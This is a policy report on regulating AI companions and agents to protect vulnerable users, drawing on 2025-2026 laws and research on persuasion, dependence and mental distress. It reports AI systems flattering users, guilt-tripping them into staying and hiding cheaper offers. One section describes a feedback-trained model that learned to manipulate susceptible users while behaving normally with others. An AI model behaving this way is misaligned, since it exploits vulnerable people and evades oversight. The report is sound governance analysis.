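# Governing AI agents to protect the people most vulnerable to their influence

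## How AI agents influence people, and who makes the rules

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals with some independence, by conversing with people, acting for them, or both. Some agents keep people company, while others answer questions, manage a diary or buy things. Any of them can affect what people believe, how they spend their money and how much time they spend on screens. Children, older people, isolated people, and those in mental distress or financial difficulty may be more exposed to these effects than others. They may also benefit more from a cheap and patient helper, which makes the rules hard to write.

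Laws aimed at this kind of influence are new. New York adopted a statute on AI companions in May 2025, and California followed that October. By the end of 2026, ten more American states had passed laws and China had national rules. The European Union applies a statute that covers all AI, and the United Kingdom's consumer regulator applies ordinary consumer law.

### What an AI agent is

In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), which enforces competition and consumer law in the UK, describes AI agents as systems that sense, decide and act. An agent senses by taking in its surroundings, such as a user's message, a web page or a price. It decides by breaking a goal into steps and choosing the next one. It acts by carrying out that step, such as making a payment, without waiting for a person to direct every move.

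The CMA uses this description partly to distinguish agents from today's chatbots, which it says mostly generate replies. Read strictly, the description excludes a chatbot built for friendship. That is sensible enough for a regulator thinking about markets, but it is a mistake when the concern is influence, because talking to someone is a way of acting on them. A chatbot instructed to keep a conversation going takes in the user's mood and chooses a reply to serve that goal, and the reply changes the user. Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, use a broader definition, in which an agent is anything that can take in its surroundings and act on them by itself in pursuit of a goal. They discuss both online purchases and digital romance there.

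A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions, whether or not it is sold for that purpose. Millions of people use such chatbots as friends, mentors and romantic partners, according to a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Users can give a chatbot's suggestion as much weight as a friend's.

A general assistant with memory can reach a similar position in another way. Someone asks it for help with a spreadsheet, then about a rash, then about a debt or a divorce. The trust they gained in it from the spreadsheet carries over to these other subjects, where it has not shown that it is reliable.

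A shopping agent can affect what people buy without changing their minds. Gabriel and colleagues imagine one that receives a request for a better phone contract, retrieves offers from a comparison site, picks one, authorises the switch and cancels the old contract. Whoever decides how that agent ranks the offers has largely settled the outcome before the user sees anything. However, the CMA expects agents to help people, including vulnerable consumers, who now lose out because comparing and switching take too much time and effort. In March 2026 it found that most shopping agents were still limited to searching, comparing and starting simple actions once the user confirmed.

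These products are likely to merge. Gabriel and colleagues point out that an agent could buy its user presents on special occasions or attend a graduation through the user's smart glasses, and that either would deepen the sense of a shared life. A companion with access to a bank card raises questions about both friendship and money.

### Persuasion, manipulation, dependence and over-reliance

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. If a chatbot presents the evidence on smoking and the user then books an appointment at a clinic, the chatbot has persuaded the user, and few people would want a law against that.

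Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. For example, when a user types "goodnight", a companion chatbot might reply that it will be lonely until morning. The software doesn't experience the hours between messages. If the reply keeps the user talking, it does so by making them feel guilty. A shopping agent can also manipulate people without words, by leaving the cheapest offer off its list.

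A person is dependent on an AI agent when they find it hard to reduce their reliance on it and that reliance harms or displaces other parts of their life. An example is a student who has twice tried to stop talking to an AI companion at night and is now failing morning classes for lack of sleep. Heavy use alone is not dependence. A blind man might ask an assistant to read him forty labels a day without any harm to the rest of his life.

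Over-reliance means deferring too readily to an agent's decisions, so that its mistakes go unchecked. It can happen without any emotional attachment to the agent. For example, a woman who lets an agent renew her home insurance every year might stop reading the policy and miss the year when it drops flood cover. The CMA worries that people who delegate for a long time become less able to spot errors. This decline is probably fastest when the agent is nearly always right.

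Manipulation can make people dependent on an agent, but they can also become dependent without it, because the agent is pleasant and always available. A law that forbids only manipulation would therefore fail to address much dependence. A law against excessive use would not protect the woman with the insurance policy, who hardly uses her agent.

### Where the influence comes from

The other mechanisms of influence draw on an AI agent's memory. The operator, meaning the company or person that makes the agent available to users, saves facts from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model along with new messages. The agent can then bring up a dead husband's name, the date of an exam or the size of an overdraft. People tend to tell more to a listener who remembers, so the operator has more facts to save. Memory also discourages users from leaving, because someone who has spent a year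 explaining herself will be reluctant to start again, and the CMA warns that consumers may find it difficult to take an agent's memory to a competitor.

The operator's system can use that store to fit an explanation to what a user already knows or, just as easily, a sales pitch to what a user is ashamed of. The CMA adds that finer personalisation could make steering harder to see. A regulator can read a printed advertisement because it is the same for every reader, but a reply written for one person leaves no public copy, and an inspector who opens a new test account will get different replies.

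Availability matters because an agent can answer when friends are asleep or doctors have waiting lists. Many people's judgement is also at its worst in the hours when nobody else is available, such as four in the morning. An agent can keep answering for months or years, and Gabriel and colleagues expect agents to become near-constant companions, as smartphones have.

Human-like expression draws people into responding socially to AI agents. Gabriel and colleagues list photorealistic avatars, human-like voices, names, pronouns and terms of endearment once reserved for other people. These are all design choices, and an operator could leave any of them out. People respond to such cues out of habit. They say thank you and feel rude breaking off a conversation, and knowing that they are talking to software may not be enough to prevent these reactions.

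Training on user approval is the least visible mechanism. After a model's initial training on a large body of text, its developer collects people's judgements of which responses they prefer and adjusts the model to make such responses more likely. Gabriel and colleagues call this preference-based fine-tuning and regard it as a promising way to bring AI systems closer to what people want. But people rate a reply when they read it, before they can see the results of relying on it. Someone may approve of a reply that calls their business plan sound, and the plan may fail a year later, when no one is collecting ratings. Over many ratings, this can push a model towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, even if no one intends it. Gabriel and colleagues also warn against agents geared to short-term and possibly sycophantic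 satisfaction of preferences, so they see the method as both a remedy and a hazard, depending on whose approval counts and when the developer asks for it.

These mechanisms reinforce one another. Suppose a 78-year-old widower starts using an assistant for recipes. He mentions his wife, and the next day the assistant asks about her. It has a warm voice, uses his name, and answers at hours when his daughter does not. When he complains that his daughter fusses, it agrees with him, because past users rewarded agreement. By autumn he consults it before he rings her. Nobody lied to him or set out to isolate him. If the assistant now recommends a funeral plan, he will listen to it more readily than he would to most salesmen. The mechanism is plausible, but researchers would have to measure how often anything like this happens.

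Operators' income can depend on these effects. Advertising and purchases inside a conversation bring in more when people stay longer. Operators that take a commission from sellers earn money from completed sales, and often earn more when the product is more expensive. The CMA fears that agents may steer people to purchases that are more profitable but suit them less well. With a flat subscription, each extra message adds to the operator's computing costs, but a subscriber who cannot bear to cancel is worth a great deal. In a notice to the industry, which appears in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, describes companions as designed to keep users engaged.

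The CMA argues that trust is a competitive asset and that operators who treat people well will do better in the long run. This argument seems right for customers who can judge what they are getting and can leave, but it is weaker for someone attached to one persona or someone who no longer checks what the agent buys.

### Who can act, and what each controls

The **model developer** trains the underlying system. It chooses which feedback shapes the model and which requests the model refuses in every product built on it. Gabriel and colleagues call the developer a third party to every relationship between a person and an AI agent, and say the developer's goals may not match the user's. When another company runs the product, the developer may know nothing about who is using it.

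The **operator**, which may be the same company, controls almost everything the user encounters, including the persona, memory, notifications, prices, age checks and crisis protocol (the procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide, self-harm or another emergency). The new statutes therefore mostly place their duties on the operator. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to whoever provides the companion to a user, and *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a similar test in California. A 2023 update to the companion app Replika illustrates the operator's power. The update blocked erotic role play and changed the underlying model, and many users were reportedly devastated. One compared the change to a partner's lobotomy. The update was partly a safeguard, so an operator that wants to make an existing product safer has to consider how the changes will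 affect people already attached to it.

**App stores and operating systems** control access to AI apps. Under a California statute that Eichen and Leong describe, operating systems ask for a user's age at account setup, and both they and app stores pass the user's age bracket to apps. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that Chinese app stores must check that a companion service has completed its safety assessment before they list it. App stores have little control over chatbots that people open in a web browser.

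**Regulators** write detailed rules, demand documents and seek penalties. The state attorney general does much of this work in New York and California. In China, the Cyberspace Administration and other central agencies do it, and in the EU, the European Commission and national authorities do. Regulators do not ordinarily see users' conversations with agents, so they rely on complaints and operators' records. California is adding an independent auditor, who will certify the results of a child safety audit under penalty of perjury, according to the legislative digest that CalMatters (2026) publishes.

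**Courts** decide individual disputes after the fact, but a ruling can change what other companies do. In November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare. Gabriel and colleagues report that a tribunal held the airline to the offer in February 2024. Adam's Law, California's second chatbot statute, will let a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, sue the operator.

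A **parent or carer** is closest to the vulnerable person but often knows the least about their conversations with the agent. Parents control the device, perhaps the account, and any settings the operator offers them. Carers of adults have less control. A daughter worried about her father's companion chatbot cannot switch it off unless he agrees or the law gives her authority over his affairs, and he may have good reasons to refuse. Many isolated adults have nobody in this role.

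### The laws on 5 December 2026

In the United States, the states have acted first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year. Twelve states had companion chatbot laws at the start of September, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

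New York passed its first law in May 2025, according to WSKG's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026, but its annual reporting duty starts in July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. Both states have since added a second law for minors, though neither new law is in force yet. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law in September, and New York Governor Hochul signed S9051B seven weeks later, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

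China's Interim Measures took effect in July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). The EU's older AI Act applies in stages. Amendments in July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new date for one main list of those systems is 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The postponement does not cover the transparency duty for systems that interact directly with people. Enforcement of the Act's transparency rules began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026).

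| Law | Place | Signed or issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Business Law, Article 47 | New York | May 2025 | 5 November 2025 |
| SB 243 | California | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | California | 10 September 2026 | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| S9051B | New York | 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 3001 | Hawaii | 2026 | By September 2026 |
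| Nine separate state laws | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Varies by state | During 2027 |
| Interim Measures on human-like interaction services | China | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| AI Act | European Union | June 2024 | 1 August 2024; general application from 2 August 2026 |

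## Measure who is affected and how badly

Most of these laws assume that AI agents affect some people more than others. Anyone writing or applying such a law needs to know how large the effects are, who bears them and whether the agent caused them. Cause is the hardest to establish. If lonely people seek out companion chatbots, a survey will find that heavy users are lonely even if the chatbots don't make anyone lonelier. A trial that randomly assigns people to a chatbot or another activity removes this problem, known as self-selection, because the two groups differ only by chance at the start.

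Measuring harm also requires a comparison. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as leaving people worse off than they would have been either without the AI companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A trial comparing a chatbot with no chatbot helps in deciding whether to restrict the product, while a trial comparing two versions of the chatbot helps in deciding how to design it. A product can do well in one trial and badly in the other. For example, a companion that cheers up an isolated man but keeps him awake by making him feel guilty for saying goodbye may be better for him than no companion, but worse than the same companion without the guilt-tripping.

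### How far AI can change minds

The evidence is best for persuasion, because researchers can randomly assign people to conversations far more easily than to friendships. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion about 14 points further than a chat on a non-political topic did. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved it 8.3 points further, and randomly recruited laypeople moved it 4.7 points further.

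The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

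In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over a control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. A pound is a small sum and the charity is genuine, so the result is weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

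Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered again about policy, usually ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on giving was undetectable after four and a half months. It is somewhat reassuring that effects on opinions fade, but people don't get back the payments they have already made.

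These experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when such a conversation has to arise on its own. They built a general assistant and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for four weeks, so that it became familiar. They then randomised 3,160 of these voters. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and 632 of them were due to have one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

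Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the smaller shift includes zero.

The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and four in ten of those participants never encountered the topic. The argument also had little effect when the assistant did make it, probably because a passing mention persuades less than a sustained case. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were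 less willing to keep using it.

This is reassuring about elections but less so about purchases, because an assistant can make a political argument only when the conversation is about politics, while a shopping agent can try to influence its user whenever they want to buy something. A pilot by Velez and colleagues is consistent with this. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so the subject was certain to come up, and secretly instructed the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The shift was 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks and undetectable after nine.

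### Whether some people are easier to persuade

Neither study shows that older, less educated or lonelier people are easier for AI to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 14 characteristics of their participants and found that two changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. The lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the proposal (8.7 points against 3.7) and among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 against 5.4). But this lead doesn't measure how easily people are persuaded. A group that is easily persuaded by anyone would move a long way for both the AI and the human persuaders, so the AI's lead in that group might look ordinary.

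People who already trust an AI assistant may plausibly be more susceptible to its influence. In the covert experiment, participants who already trusted the assistant moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, a difference that chance could easily produce. The heaviest earlier users also moved more, though most of the subgroup differences were statistically indistinguishable. The average effect was so small that the experiment was unlikely to show which groups were more susceptible. Judging roughly from its margin of error, two equal halves of the sample would have had to differ by about 0.07 standard deviations, twice the average effect, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

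The people most at risk may also have been absent from the covert experiment. About a fifth of the participants were 65 or older, but the researchers invited 4.97 million voters by email and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. To stay in the study, participants had to keep up with surveys and regular use for three months. A man with early dementia who no longer manages his own email would almost certainly not have taken part.

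Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested the danger to older people more directly. They sent AI-written phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link, to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The experiment shows that such emails work on some older people, but because it had no younger comparison group, it doesn't show whether they work better on older people than on younger people.

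Direct evidence is even scarcer for children, because the persuasion experiments enrolled only adults. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and a third had chosen one over a real person for a conversation about something important. The survey measures exposure and willingness to confide, not whether a 13-year-old believes a chatbot's false statement more readily than a 40-year-old does. De Freitas hypothesizes that adolescents may be especially open to a chatbot that appears to need them, because their social sensitivity outpaces their impulse control. For now, the case for protecting children rests mostly on what psychologists know about development in general.

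### Companionship and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports an early trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

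By the end, participants as a whole were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. In Knox and colleagues' terms, the trial allows comparisons between designs, but not between any design and having no chatbot.

Comparing designs at equal usage can miss harm that a design causes by increasing usage. For the same amount of daily use, people with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than people with text, on a scale from 1 to 5. But the voice also increased use, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time leaves out the effect of that extra use, and the comparison no longer fully preserves the random assignment.

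People who spent longer with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. This is a correlation, because participants chose how far to go beyond the five minutes. Someone whose relationship broke up in week two might have talked more to ChatGPT and felt lonelier, without either causing the other. Participants also used the chatbot very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes, far less than the people clinicians worry about.

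In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The researchers checked time-stamped screenshots to confirm that people took part, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they reported on their relationships.

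After one and two weeks, the Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the comparison group (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week), but the difference had gone by day 21. This is hard to interpret, because the chatbot may have made people want more company or made them more aware of lacking it.

The null result deserves moderate weight. With about 77 people in each group, a trial like this would reliably detect a difference of around 0.45 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. The trial also lasted only three weeks, while a relationship with a companion may last years. Still, it is evidence against the claim that ten minutes a day with a companion quickly makes an ordinary adult much lonelier or much less lonely.

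Within the Replika group, Guingrich and Graziano found that people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match), but initial loneliness did not predict this. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones, though their scores on a separate scale of social health were no different. The researchers interpret this to mean that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn leads to social effects. Randomisation does not support this causal claim, because participants were not randomly assigned to want company. If the claim is right, a regulator should care more about whether someone badly wants company at the time than about whether they belong to a lonely group.

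### What users' relationships look like over time

Trials of newcomers may miss what happens to people who are already attached. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' views of the new chatbot were converging on their views of their own companions. A single-session safety test will therefore probably miss much of the relationship. All the participants already used companions, and people who don't might never have warmed to the generic chatbot.

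Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five profiles, from those who treat it as an object to those who feel closely bonded to it. Contrary to the popular picture, the bonded group, 6.5% of the sample, reported the lowest loneliness, and the group that treats AI as an object reported the highest. The data were collected at a single point in time, so bonding may relieve loneliness, or people with fuller social lives may find it easier to bond with anything. The profiles accounted for 34% of the variation in how close and cared for the AI made people feel, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness, so a person can feel cared for by a chatbot and still be lonely.

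Surveys depend on what people notice about themselves, so *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations instead. It examined 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role play. It looked for behaviours that might indicate dependence, such as trouble stopping or handing important judgements to the chatbot, and recorded visible harm separately. At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in about 12 of the histories (10.5%).

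A law that treated every sign of reliance as an injury would cover 63% of these users, though only 10% showed harm in their chats. The 10% figure could be too low, because a transcript won't show a lost job or a neglected child unless the user mentions it. It could also be too high for users in general, since people who donate their chats may be unusually involved in them.

Public forums offer far more material, but of much lower quality. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drew 8,207 accounts of interactions from 248,830 Reddit posts and inferred signs of addiction from the text. Disruption to daily life appeared with chatbots in the role of coach (25%) or guardian (19%) more often than the attention given to AI romance would suggest. Nobody diagnosed the posters, and people who write on a forum about their chatbot are hardly typical. The researchers also kept only popular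 posts from the largest forum, which probably favours dramatic ones. The percentages don't measure how common addiction is, but they are a good reason to study coaching products as well as romantic chatbots.

### Evidence that companions help

The best evidence of benefit concerns short-term relief. De Freitas reviews experiments, some of them his own, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain most of the reduction. Over a week of daily use, each conversation brought relief, but the relief did not build up. This fits the 21-day trial quite well and suggests that a chat can make an evening easier without changing how lonely someone is in general.

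How we judge a companion chatbot depends heavily on what it replaces. In another study that De Freitas describes, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, which may have helped them. For a student with willing classmates, the chatbot is probably the worse option. A housebound woman of 85 may have no peer to text, so for her the chatbot should be compared with what she would otherwise do, such as watching television.

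In a six-week study, college students given a wellness companion had better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than students who were not given one. The comparison group was given nothing to do instead, so some of the gain may come from taking part in any activity. Guingrich and Graziano's trial controlled for this by having its comparison group play word games, and it found no lasting difference. The results may also differ because a product built for student wellbeing works better than Replika.

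The most serious benefit claimed for AI companions is that they prevent suicides. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to stop them from taking their own lives. This is a poor estimate of lives saved, because nobody can check what those users would otherwise have done, and the survey could not include anyone who had died or many of those who had given up on the app. But ignoring these reports would be wrong. Regulators routinely act on users' own accounts of harm, which have the same weaknesses, and if even a small part of these reports is accurate, a rule that denied such people access could lead to deaths.

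### People in mental distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time, that is roughly 560,000 people in the first category and 1.2 million in each of the others.

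These figures count people in distress who use ChatGPT, and they would be large even if ChatGPT had never made anyone worse. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough that any product with 800 million users will reach many people who have them. The figures also depend on OpenAI's own definitions and detection methods, and because these events are rare, a slightly looser definition could change the count a lot. The yearly total must be higher than the weekly figure, since different people go through crises in different weeks.

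Health records give more direct evidence of harm. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have done harm, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number is probably higher, because a note mentions a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or the clinician asks. The records also can't establish how much of the harm the chatbot caused, since a person's emerging delusions may lead them to spend whole nights with a chatbot, and its agreement may then make the delusions worse.

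To separate them, researchers would need to know which came first and how similar patients who didn't use chatbots fared over the same months. Assigning people with psychosis to use a flattering chatbot would be indefensible, but it might be acceptable to offer some patients help cutting down on chatbot use and compare them with patients who received ordinary care. That trial would show whether cutting down helps.

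### Models that learn to single out susceptible users

The harm in the cases so far could be accidental. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training could lead a model to target particular people. They trained a language model to earn better ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. Most of these users rewarded sensible replies, but a minority rewarded harmful ones, such as encouragement to start taking a drug again.

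The trained model used cues in the conversation to identify susceptible users. It manipulated them and behaved normally with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Nobody had instructed it to do this. Susceptible users rated harmful replies highly and other users rated them poorly, so the model got the highest total rating by treating the two groups differently.

The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training data and having another model filter out bad conversations. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation that was harder to catch. Simulated users are cruder than real ones, and their weaknesses may have been easier to spot. But a deployed agent with a year of memories about someone has far more information about them than a single scripted conversation provides.

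A few months later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that held sycophancy in check. The episode confirms that user feedback can push a deployed model towards flattery. It is not evidence of targeting, because the model flattered users in general, which is largely why people noticed so quickly. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, the complaints might have looked like noise.

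### What an average hides

Suppose an operator measures its users' wellbeing on a 100-point scale before and after they use its AI companion for a year. Two per cent lose 10 points each, and the other 98% gain half a point each.

| Users | Share | Change per person | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 2% | −10 | −0.20 |
| Helped | 98% | +0.5 | +0.49 |
| All | 100% | | +0.29 |

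Suppose an AI agent has a million users, of whom 980,000 gain half a point of wellbeing and 20,000 lose 10 points. The operator can truthfully report that average wellbeing rose by 0.29 points. But half a point may be too little for anyone to feel, while 10 points might be the difference between coping and being admitted to hospital. Averaging treats 20 barely noticeable gains as fair compensation for one person's 10-point loss, and a regulator may well reject that trade-off.

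A small trial might not include any of the people who were harmed. In a group of 78, the number who completed the Replika arm of the 21-day trial, we would expect one or two people from the harmed 2%, with about a one in five chance of none. A larger trial would include some, but its average result could still hide the harm to them.

Looking at the right subgroup makes the harm much easier to see. If everyone in the harmed 2% belongs to the tenth of users who had recently lost a partner, then one in five of the bereaved loses 10 points, and the bereaved fall by 1.6 on average while everybody else gains. But the operator can see this only if it asked about bereavement at the start. If it searches through dozens of subgroups afterwards, it will find some that got worse by chance.

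Another remedy is to count the people who got much worse, which also requires a comparison group. Some people drop 10 points in any year because they fall ill or lose a job. If 5% of users and 5% of comparable non-users drop that far, the product probably hasn't added to the number. If 7% of users and 5% of non-users do, it probably has, though nobody could tell which users got worse because of it.

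### Choosing what to measure, and what it costs

Someone who has to commission evidence can choose among several methods, and each has a price beyond the money.

| Method | What it can show | What it tends to miss | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to a chatbot or another activity | The average effect of starting to use it | Rare or slow harm, and people already attached | One group goes without any benefit |
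| Random variation of one feature in a live product | The effect of a design choice | Whether the product as a whole does good | Some users get the worse version, perhaps unknowingly |
| Donated conversations | What dependence looks like as it develops | People who won't donate, and life outside the chat | Strangers read intimate material |
| Operators' usage records | How common warning signs are | Cause, and anything the operator chose not to define | The operator scans private messages |
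| Health records | Severe cases in clinical detail | People who never see a doctor | Researchers search medical notes |

A randomized test in the live product is probably the best way to gather evidence for a rule about one feature, such as a persona that begs users to stay. It tests the feature on the product's own users, and on enough of them to reveal rare harm. Operators already run such tests to increase use. A regulator could ask them to record sleep, loneliness and spending as well as minutes of use, and to report how many people got much worse with each version. The regulator would have to require consent and a rule for stopping early, because the test may harm someone.

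Privacy concerns limit all of this work. Nguyen and colleagues ran their analysis on their own computers to avoid sending donated chats to an outside company. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a better persuader. Subgroup analysis makes the privacy problem worse because it requires asking people about debts, diagnoses and bereavements before any harm has occurred. An operator could use those answers to protect its users or to sell to them. An independent research body could instead hold the answers and give the operator only totals for each group, but this would make it harder for the operator to help any particular person.

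## Decide whom the rules protect and which products they cover

Severe harm from AI agents probably falls on a small share of users, and researchers can't yet identify them with much confidence. Rule writers still have to decide whom to protect. They can protect specific groups such as children, protect all users equally, or require the agent to respond to what is happening to a person at the time, whoever that person is. They also have to define which products the rule covers, because it won't help someone whose AI agent falls outside it.

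### Rules for named groups

Most current laws single out one group, nearly always children. Adam's Law and New York's S9051B protect people under 18, and the heightened duties that Tobey and colleagues found in other states also protect minors. China's Measures cover older people too, but much less strictly. According to Latham & Watkins, operators may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, while for older users they must give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings and respond quickly to requests for help. The EU's AI Act is broader, covering age, disability and social or economic situation.

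Regulators can check whether operators follow a rule based on age. An inspector can find out whether an operator switched off romantic role play on every account marked as under 18, but would struggle to tell whether its software had correctly judged that a user was lonely. An age rule also applies from the first message, and once the operator knows a user's age, nobody has to read the conversation to apply it.

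A further argument for protecting children as a group is that chatbots may shape what they expect of other people. Suppose a 14-year-old spends an hour every evening with a chatbot boyfriend who is never tired or busy and never disagrees with her. She enjoys it, and nothing she types would worry a clinician, but she may be forming her idea of what a boyfriend is. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue at length against group-based rules, but they concede that what matters most for minors is how thousands of ordinary conversations shape a child's expectations before the child can question them. No single conversation would reveal that influence, so age is the only warning available.

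Rules that restrict a whole group also harm members who were never at risk and those whom the agent was helping. A rule that takes features away from a 17-year-old who is failing school because of them also takes them away from one who relies on the agent because he can't talk to his parents.

### Rules for every user

A uniform rule can restrict what AI agents say to anyone, or it can make companies responsible for the safety of the product no matter who uses it. The usual objections to uniform rules apply mainly to restrictions on speech.

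Xu and colleagues object to rules that make a chatbot refuse sensitive subjects or drop sympathy from its replies for all users. They argue that such rules take away real support from isolated people and misidentify the source of harm, which is usually how a relationship develops rather than any one sentence. A chatbot that offers warm sympathy can do the same damage as one that coolly lists options if both are available without limit. People who lose a sympathetic chatbot on a regulated service may also move to an unregulated one. This last objection is a reasonable guess, but Xu and colleagues give no figures for how many would move.

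The case for protecting adults through product safety is stronger. In early 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other American advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, published the People-First Chatbot Bill. It is a model for state legislatures, and more than 70 organisations have endorsed it. Its supporters argue that chatbots are products, so a company whose chatbot injures someone should be as liable as the maker of a charger that starts a fire. The bill would also stop companies from using conversations to target advertising, limit their use of chats to profile people, and require safeguards against chatbots that pose as qualified doctors, lawyers or financial advisers. Companies would need adults' consent to train on their chats, but even this bill treats children differently, banning training on their chats altogether.

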